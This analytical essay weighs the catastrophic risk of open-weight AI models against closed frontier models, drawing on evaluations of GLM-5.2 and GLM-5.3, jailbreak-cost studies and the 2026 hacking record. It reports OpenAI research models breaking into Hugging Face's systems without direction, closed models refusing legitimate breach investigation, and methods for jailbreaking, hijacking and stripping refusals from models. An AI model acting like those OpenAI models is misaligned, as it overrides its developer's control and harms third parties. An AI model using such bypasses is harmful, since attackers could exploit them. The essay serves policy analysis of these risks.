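*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives some support to the claim about computing power. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power so that they can test more ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress on training methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this formula, quadrupling both labour and research compute quadruples progress, while quadrupling labour alone slightly more than doubles it (4^0.55 is about 2.1).

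Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR guessed 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, followers are in a worse position than METR's guess implies, because a capable open model would give them labour but not the compute to test its ideas. Tadepalli therefore favours regulations that restrict research compute.

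The same formula suggests that a shortage of computing power would slow followers without stopping them. A follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would improve its training methods at about 35% of the leader's pace (0.1^0.45). But AI labour needs computing power too, and a follower with a tenth of both the labour and the research compute would improve its methods at a tenth of the leader's pace. An amateur would be much further behind, even with a copy of the leader's best model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do.

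Followers can also copy results without repeating the research. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 forum post, gave the example of models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, and within months other developers had copied the method, sometimes for less than $5,000. After $4,500 of further training, one very small model was competitive with leading models at high-school mathematics, though it remained bad at almost everything else. Computing power therefore limits who can make such a discovery more than who can use it afterwards.

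danielms thinks the gap is probably widening and cites METR's study. Public measurements do not clearly show this. The best open-weight models trailed by about three months on Epoch AI's index in October 2025. If the leaders had doubled their pace that month while followers kept to their old one, the lag would have reached about eight and a half months by December 2026. Even if the leaders had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, it would have reached about six. Raschka's figure for December was 93 days, on a different index. Either the followers sped up as well, by copying or by using AI in their own research, or much of the leaders' gain is in models they have not released. Only the second explanation fits danielms's claim, and outsiders cannot yet tell which is right.

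The argument from computing power is fairly convincing about who could push far past today's frontier alone. It is much less convincing as evidence that followers will stay far behind once a leader has made the discoveries. It is also weaker for large companies and governments, which could gather much more computing power for a single project than an amateur could.

### Whether a lead gives time to prepare

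Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has a different reason to worry less about open models. The best closed models are about six months ahead. If they are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their developers intend, they can use that time to warn people about a dangerous open model and prepare a response. Alexander expects defence to have the advantage even after that.

Faster research at the frontier could strengthen this argument. If leaders progress twice as fast, a six-month lead contains a year of progress at the old pace, and an aligned AI would have better tools for defence. But the leader would have to use that time for defence and know that its models were aligned. If they were misaligned, faster research would make them dangerous sooner.

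Alexander does not claim that this condition holds, and says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in a filter meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. A leading company such as Anthropic can therefore overlook a problem for longer than the whole lead in Alexander's argument, although this gap was a failure of safeguards and is little evidence of what the models were trying to do.

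Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, without OpenAI's direction and for several days without its knowledge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, and says that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An AI system therefore harmed another company before any customer could use it, so a rule that required testing only before release would have come too late.

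The incident was far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI regained control, but it counts against the assumption that a leader's models will act as protectors while it is ahead. Supporters of the follower view can also cite the incident. Perrigo reports that many people saw it as a sign of worse attacks once open models reach the same level.

Alexander has also defended using a lead more actively. Under what Alexander calls plan C, the more careful companies go as fast as they can, build very powerful AI well before anyone else, and then work on making it safe. They release it just before less careful companies would overtake them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Buterin finds Alexander's version more thoughtful than open calls for American dominance, but thinks the two are the same policy in practice, because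 in both, the people who consider themselves the good side speed up to stay ahead of everyone else.

Buterin expresses only medium confidence, but the objection is right about a practical weakness in the plan. Any leader can describe itself as the careful one, and outsiders have little way to check. Plan C also requires a company to race until it has a large lead, then stop and use that lead to work on safety. If the lead is smaller than expected, the company will have built the dangerous system early and have little time to make it safe.

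### Losing control of an open model

The arguments so far mostly assume that loss of control would happen inside a leading company. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that it could also happen elsewhere, because people outside the frontier companies could build powerful autonomous systems from open models. The paper does not oppose open models in general, but it argues that this risk is at least as severe as the risk from within those companies. It is also harder to reduce. A frontier company can monitor its own systems, limit their access and shut them down, but nobody can do that for every copy of a downloaded model, and some users will deliberately run one without safeguards or tell it to act as it likes.

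In a later post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, the same writer examines defences that Amodei proposed in an essay. Nearly all of them depend on bad actors not having the model's weights, so they fail for open models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, replied to a version of this argument in the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*. His scenario leaves out open models almost entirely. He said that a one-year lag would make a model irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds up enormously. By the time someone released an open model as capable as the previous year's best, he argued, the leaders would have large numbers of superintelligent systems, which could find a terrorist group using the open model or limit the damage if they failed to stop it. He was not confident in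 this and invited the writer to publish a competing scenario.

The writer asked how an AI with the best capabilities of 2027 could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning in 2028, when anyone could run it without safeguards. Kokotajlo's answer is coherent if progress is fast enough, because an AI that could overpower today's defences might have no chance against much more capable systems a year later. But the answer depends on extremely fast acceleration, and when the writer asked for research to support that, Kokotajlo could cite only the scenario's own forecasts.

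With progress that fast, open models would matter little whether or not the leaders' systems were aligned. Aligned systems could contain the open models, and unaligned systems would probably have caused the catastrophe before the open models appeared. With slower progress, a model one year behind the frontier could still do a lot of harm, and there would be no superintelligent defender to stop it. METR's finding of a doubling makes such fast progress more plausible than it seemed a year earlier, but a doubling is far short of what Kokotajlo's reply requires.

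A deliberate slowdown would also lengthen the period in which open models matter. The writer argues that slowing the frontier companies could reduce the risk of losing control of their systems but increase misuse of less capable AI, because people would wait longer for superintelligent AI to defend them. The kind of halt danielms wants could therefore make catastrophe less likely overall while increasing open models' share of the remaining risk.

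## GLM-5.2: a near-frontier open model tested for safeguards

How much risk an open model adds depends partly on what it will help people do. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the main example supporting the view that catastrophic risk concentrates among fast followers. SaferAI, CAISI and the security company Irregular all tested it after its release.

### Why outsiders tested it

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. The company released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026, according to Lambert (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and published the weights three days later. The model scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The next-best open-weight models scored 44.

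GLM-5.2 also cost roughly half as much to run as the two closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The article reported that security researchers worried that advanced hacking was becoming much more affordable.

Outsiders had to test GLM-5.2 to learn what it would help with, because Z.ai said little about these dangers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company published no results of its own on hacking, safeguards or how well the model resists attempts to take it over. Z.ai co-wrote Tse and colleagues' general framework for open-weight models, but The Next Web reports that it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

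### What it could do

CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, using a method that examiners use to compare students. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

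This is how CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall. A separate scale for hacking put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It was further behind the strongest closed models on two hacking benchmarks:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

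ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit on a scale from causing a crash to running code of its choice. CTF-Archive measures the share of 285 difficult security puzzles that a model solves. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these tests, so the scores measure the models' abilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

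Developers can overrate their own models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar results for hacking. Irregular ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tasks. The easiest set covered limited technical problems, and GLM-5.2 solved three that required several linked steps and a change of approach when the first one failed. It completed none of the multi-stage attacks in the second set, though it often finished the scouting or an early break-in. The last set required finding new flaws in real software, with no fixed route to an answer, and GLM-5.2 made some progress but solved none of the tasks.

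Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's techniques were about as sophisticated as those of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the model was less reliable and worse at long chains of dependent steps. AISI had also seen it stall partway through a long simulated attack, so the weakness on long chains is probably real.

An attacker with good tools might get further than these tests suggest. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks. Claude Opus solved 35 when run inside Graphistry's software for managing investigations. eWeek attributes part of such differences to the software, which would also affect how well an open model performs.

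### What it refused

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields, but the unfinished benchmark cannot show how far GLM-5.2 was behind Opus 4.7 at hacking.

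CAISI's results were more mixed. It tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building a working attack without any openly malicious purpose.

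The difference in purpose may explain why SaferAI saw no refusals and CAISI saw many. Much hacking work looks the same whether the goal is to break into a system or protect it. A model that refuses only when users admit to bad intentions will stop some careless attackers but few serious ones.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the results show that GLM-5.2 is more willing to help than the American models, but not how useful that help would be.

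GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried the best of 31 public attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. This strength protects the model's user from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the user from using the model to harm others.

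CAISI ran the American models with the filters that the public gets, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no filters. This is a fair comparison of what a person gets from a closed American model and from a private copy of GLM-5.2. It is not a fair comparison of the companies' online services, because Z.ai can filter the version it hosts, which CAISI did not test. If anything, the comparison understates the risk from GLM-5.2, since CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and an attacker could remove them.

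### Why publishing the weights defeats most safeguards

The safeguards on a closed model are layered, so one failure need not be enough to cause harm. If a filter misses a dangerous request, the model may still refuse it, a second filter may block the answer, and the developer may later notice a suspicious pattern and ban the account. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this layering defence in depth in its November 2025 update.

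Publishing the weights removes every safeguard except the trained refusals. Whoever runs the model becomes responsible for monitoring it, and an attacker has no reason to do so. A hospital or a bank may monitor it well, and good tools are available. For example, in the week of SaferAI's results, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules.

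The refusals are part of the weights, so people can remove them too. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that this takes little money or expertise, and that people have published thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Once one person publishes such a version, everyone else can download it.

Even if nobody has removed a model's refusals, they protect less when no developer is monitoring its use. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success. A developer that banned attackers after five attempts would limit their overall chance of success to 29%. Someone with a private copy can keep trying, and would have a 99.9% chance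 of succeeding within 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent because attackers learn from their failures, but that makes a ban even more valuable.

The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which the developer can prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which how openly a developer releases a model depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. But CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights, and published the findings on 17 July. The findings could still help people prepare for the model, but they came too late to affect its release.

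### Whether the frontier of capability is the frontier of risk

Papadatos's claim that these two frontiers differ is easiest to test on hacking, because models have been scored on it. Suppose the help a model gives attackers is its ExploitBench score multiplied by the share of their requests that get through. GLM-5.2 refused nothing on these tasks, so it gets its full score of 21.4. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, so it helps attackers less than GLM-5.2 does if its safeguards stop more than 44% of their requests. For Mythos Preview, the threshold is 63%. SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 suggests that a well-guarded closed model can comfortably exceed such thresholds, and on these assumptions Papadatos is right.

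The assumption that help rises in proportion to the score is weak, because ExploitBench rewards partial progress and an attack that gets halfway may do no damage. If only complete attacks by an unaided model counted, GLM-5.2's contribution would be zero based on Irregular's two harder sets of tasks, however little it refused. But a skilled person could take over where the model gets stuck, so GLM-5.2 is probably more useful to people who already know something about hacking than to complete novices.

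The size of the gap also matters, because a weaker model without safeguards is the more dangerous one for misuse only if it is good enough to do the harm in question. When a leader first develops a new dangerous capability, no one else has it, so the risk depends on that leader's safeguards and security. Once a follower's open model has the capability too, Papadatos's claim applies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a lag of four to seven months in hacking, so the leader would be the only source for a short time.

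The claim applies much less to loss of control. Filters, refusals and bans mainly protect against bad users, and no bad user was directing the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the greatest danger is an AI system that only the most advanced developer can build, that risk is concentrated at the frontier regardless of GLM-5.2's refusal rate.

Refusals like those that stopped SaferAI from finishing its benchmark can also hinder people defending against an attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a breach after a commercial frontier model refused to help. A closed developer can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, but a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to be vetted.

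### When closed models' safeguards fail

The comparison with Claude makes closed models look safer than many of them are. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared the safeguards of four closed models under identical conditions. FAR.AI built a toolkit that generated attacks automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

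xAI's Grok 4.5 was the weakest. An attack that worked in every field FAR.AI tested cost $58 to find, and one that worked for hacking alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000, more than 240 times the figure for Grok.

FAR.AI cautions that these costs assume an attacker who uses its own tools with little effort, and that an expert could do better. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also did not try every kind of attack, so a model that resisted the attacks it tried is not necessarily secure.

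This finding weakens the case against GLM-5.2 in particular. Irregular found GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly similar at hacking, though Gemini was better at completing long attacks. Someone willing to spend a few hundred dollars in July 2026 could therefore have got comparable help from a closed model, so GLM-5.2 added less risk than it appears to when compared only with Claude. The finding also means that weak safeguards are not limited to followers or to China.

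The usual reply is that a closed model's developer can patch it. FAR.AI's results support this, because every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. Even before Google adopts those defences, an attacker who uses Gemini leaves records on Google's computers and risks losing access partway through the attack.

The reply is sound, but it covers only what developers can do. FAR.AI called the weaknesses fixable but did not report that xAI or Google had fixed them. Even a company that takes safeguards seriously can be slow, as Anthropic was when it overlooked a gap in a filter for eleven months. If a closed developer takes a year to repair a weakness, an open model of similar ability will probably have appeared by then, and the repair will come too late to make much difference at that level of ability.

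FAR.AI adds that attackers who are refused by one model will probably try another, so security depends heavily on the available models with the weakest safeguards. This favours the view that risk concentrates among fast followers. As long as people can download GLM-5.2, better safeguards on Grok and Gemini mainly prevent misuse of capabilities that GLM-5.2 lacks.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

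A developer can turn this reasoning around and argue that its own open model is harmless because similar ones are already available. Checking this claim requires measuring the model's marginal risk, a concept that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) credits to Kapoor and colleagues (2024). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes one of the more careful attempts, which OpenAI made before releasing its gpt-oss models that month.

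The researchers reasoned that tests of gpt-oss as released would understate the danger, because attackers could train it further. So they trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the best open-weight models of the time.

The trained versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier of open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

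OpenAI was judging its own release, and attackers may later find better training methods than its researchers did. Still, the study estimated how capable a determined attacker could make the model, which CAISI did not try to do when it tested GLM-5.2.

The comparison with o3 measured gpt-oss against a fixed level of danger, so a much stronger model might have failed if OpenAI had repeated the comparison a year later. The comparison with other open-weight models has no fixed baseline, because every release raises it for the next one. Before GLM-5.2, the best open-weight models scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index, so GLM-5.2's score of 51 was a substantial advance. Once it was out, another developer could publish a model that also scored 51 and truthfully say that it added almost nothing. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose hacking skill Fasano and colleagues examined, had raised the baseline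 again.

Developers use such comparisons. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated a new model's chemical-weapons risk as limited, partly because its knowledge of chemistry was comparable to that of other open-weight models. The report also judged that the model's knowledge did not go beyond publicly available science. This is a stronger reason because it does not depend on what competitors have released.

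The same argument can loosen the safeguards on closed models. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, a newsletter that defends open weights, approvingly quotes the investor David Sacks, who sees no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. If American companies took that advice, they would weaken their own safeguards when a Chinese developer published a model with weak ones.

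Small additions to the risk build up, even though each of these arguments can be correct at the time. Withholding a model that adds no risk doesn't prevent any harm, and refusing a request that a free model will answer mostly inconveniences honest users. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, would avoid this buildup, because a model that crossed it would be too dangerous to publish regardless of what rivals had done. Like other voluntary schemes, it would need most of the capable developers to take part.

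## From Claude Mythos to GLM-5.3: what happened when hacking skill spread

In 2026, a frontier developer withheld a model because of its hacking skill. Less than five months later, a fast follower published the weights of a model that was nearly as good at hacking. If followers are the main source of misuse risk, serious attacks should have become more common after that release. We can check this only partially because the record is still short.

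### From 50 partners to anyone

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but judged it too dangerous to release publicly, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts. Instead, it gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 security vulnerabilities in critical software.

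Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the defenders that used the model. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a search for ways to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. AI searched for these escapes much more thoroughly than older automated testing, but it could not get around some of Firefox's layered defences. After several earlier escapes of one kind, Mozilla had redesigned the part of the browser they relied on instead of fixing each flaw separately. Redesigns like this are a good use of a head start because they also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

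Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the Five Eyes security agencies' June warning to mean that they no longer thought anyone could restrict powerful hacking skills to benign actors.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it tested its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model. It published the weights later that month, after acknowledging that it would then have no control over how people modified or used them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking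 models.

### How close the two models are

Much of the evidence that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues ran both models on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome. GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits, or working attacks, in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview built 56, as Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026). That difference could easily be chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

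Z.ai's own tests compared GLM-5.3 with a different Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, but was much worse at exploiting them.

| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
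| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

Z.ai benefits from high scores, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so neither company is neutral. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn points out Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right about the danger.

In an outside assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Irregular, another outside tester, gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.2 had completed none of the multi-stage attacks Irregular gave it. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading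 closed models at whole attacks, but it was probably closer to Mythos Preview at building single exploits.

The two models' safeguards differed far more than their skills. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco notes that the simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model would help, not whether an attack would have succeeded. Anthropic's team also removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals on its first attempt, for about $4,400 of computing. Other developers had published versions with the refusals removed within days of the weights' release.

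### What people predicted in April

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert collected several of the April forecasts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Mowshowitz wrote that it would give attackers previously unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all the software on Earth and cause chaos. In *Claude Mythos #2*, he supported Anthropic's decision to restrict access and expected a scramble to secure key systems. Kemba Walden, a former US national cyber director, put the warning in the title of *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything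 and we aren’t ready* (2026).

Others expected less harm. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compared AI to better lock cutters for bicycle thieves in a place where many bicycles have flimsy locks or none. If attackers already have plenty of easy targets, better tools may change less than people fear.

Anthropic was right that the skill would spread soon. The forecasts of harm are harder to check, because Anthropic described only what could happen and none of the forecasts Lambert quotes includes a timeframe for the damage. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also imagining that attackers had Mythos in April, before defenders had used it to fix much.

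### What followed

Lambert reports that people began to speak of "Black October" late that month, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Security breach responders were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major incident, but Lambert considers it weak evidence of a new danger because the cryptocurrency industry has always had many hacks.

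*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, the number seems to have about doubled. The share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws among the first 100,000 of 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025. The damage may have grown faster or slower than the number of exploited flaws, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

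Better record-keeping explains part of the surge. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by FIRST, an association of security teams. FIRST was already seeing more than it had expected in February. It attributed the increase to AI, but also to a 449% rise in advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub and to VulnCheck's work through a backlog of unnumbered flaws. With six weeks of the year left, the actual total was more than 50% above the mid-year forecast.

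The surge is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular. A disclosure often means someone found a flaw and reported it so the software's maker could fix it, and defenders were using closed models to do this on a large scale. Months of work with Mythos Preview could have produced many of October's disclosures even if Z.ai had never published anything.

The Epoch AI study *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what GLM-5.3 lets an attacker do. The researchers found that the model could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published into attacks before users received the update. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, and spending a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser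 produced no working attack. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall, and their result does not show that criminals carried out such attacks.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been fine

On 6 October, before the worst of that month's disclosures, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a step change in risk. His main evidence was that anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month and little had visibly changed.

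This was bolder than Lambert's position in April. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, criticised alarm about open models but conceded that one as capable as Mythos was a harder case. Earlier fears, such as those about GPT-4 and biology, had been more hypothetical than the danger to computer systems.

On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and admitted to not being an expert in cybersecurity. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a change that would force the software industry into expensive, hard work, and that some people in AI safety deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability. But Lambert still saw a difference between extra work for technology companies and the collapse of public infrastructure. So far the chaos had been limited to companies that run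 large digital products, though Lambert accepted that this could change.

A quiet month is little evidence that a risk is small. Suppose that releasing a model like GLM-5.3 leads to an average of one disastrous attack a year, at random times. About 39 days passed between the end of the two-week delay and Lambert's October claim. The chance of no disaster in that time would be e^(−39/365), or about 90%. Over three years, it would be about 5%. Someone who had thought a rate of one a year and a rate of zero equally likely would, after 39 days without a disaster, lower the probability of one a year only from 50% to about 47%. Attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do, so the first month is likely to be quieter than later ones.

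The public record also leaves out attacks that victims keep quiet, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's first report on its July breach. The company had evidence of thousands of actions but did not know whether the attacker used an open model or a closed one with its safeguards defeated. It found out five days later because OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, a disclosure that a criminal would be unlikely to make.

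Lambert also argues, according to Blanco, that most known attacks involving AI have been publicly attributed to closed models. But the developer of a closed model can find misuse in its own records and publish a report, whereas nobody collects such records from private copies of GLM-5.3. Closed models would therefore appear in more reports even if attackers used open and closed models equally. It can also be unclear which kind of model was used in a known attack. Shortly before GLM-5.3's announcement, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

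The larger problem with Lambert's argument is that defenders had a head start before GLM-5.3's release. By late August, Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for almost five months. If Anthropic had released the weights in April, attackers and defenders would have received them on the same day. Lambert uses the record to argue that nobody needed the head start, but any harm it prevented would not appear in that record.

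An open model with much of Mythos Preview's skill, released after months of preparation, caused no publicly known disaster in its first two months. That is some evidence against predictions of immediate collapse and a reason to value the preparation.

### Whether open models help defenders

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), backed by several companies, was published on 24 July, three weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and it expects open models to let many teams find and fix flaws. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

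The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Lambert's newsletter, but not Anthropic. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. A company can consistently support open weights in general and object to this kind of model, but the letter contains no such exception.

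The usual example of the defenders' argument is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help with its July breach. The company needed AI to analyse records that contained real attack commands, and the closed models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker.

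The example is a better argument for releasing GLM-5.2 than for releasing GLM-5.3. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that would read attack commands without refusing, and reading them takes less skill than building a new attack. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, and it would have remained available if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed.

Z.ai defends GLM-5.3 by arguing that an open world also needs "an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and says its GLM models have found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious. The Epoch AI study also helped defenders, because the researchers told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

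The main reply is that patching takes longer than attacking. In an Anthropic study, Mythos Preview turned 21 Windows fixes into eight complete attacks, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Axios adds that most attacks use known flaws that organisations have not yet patched. Security teams often have to test an update for crashes and may have to shut systems down to install it. A better model can speed up some of that testing, but a hospital still has to schedule the downtime.

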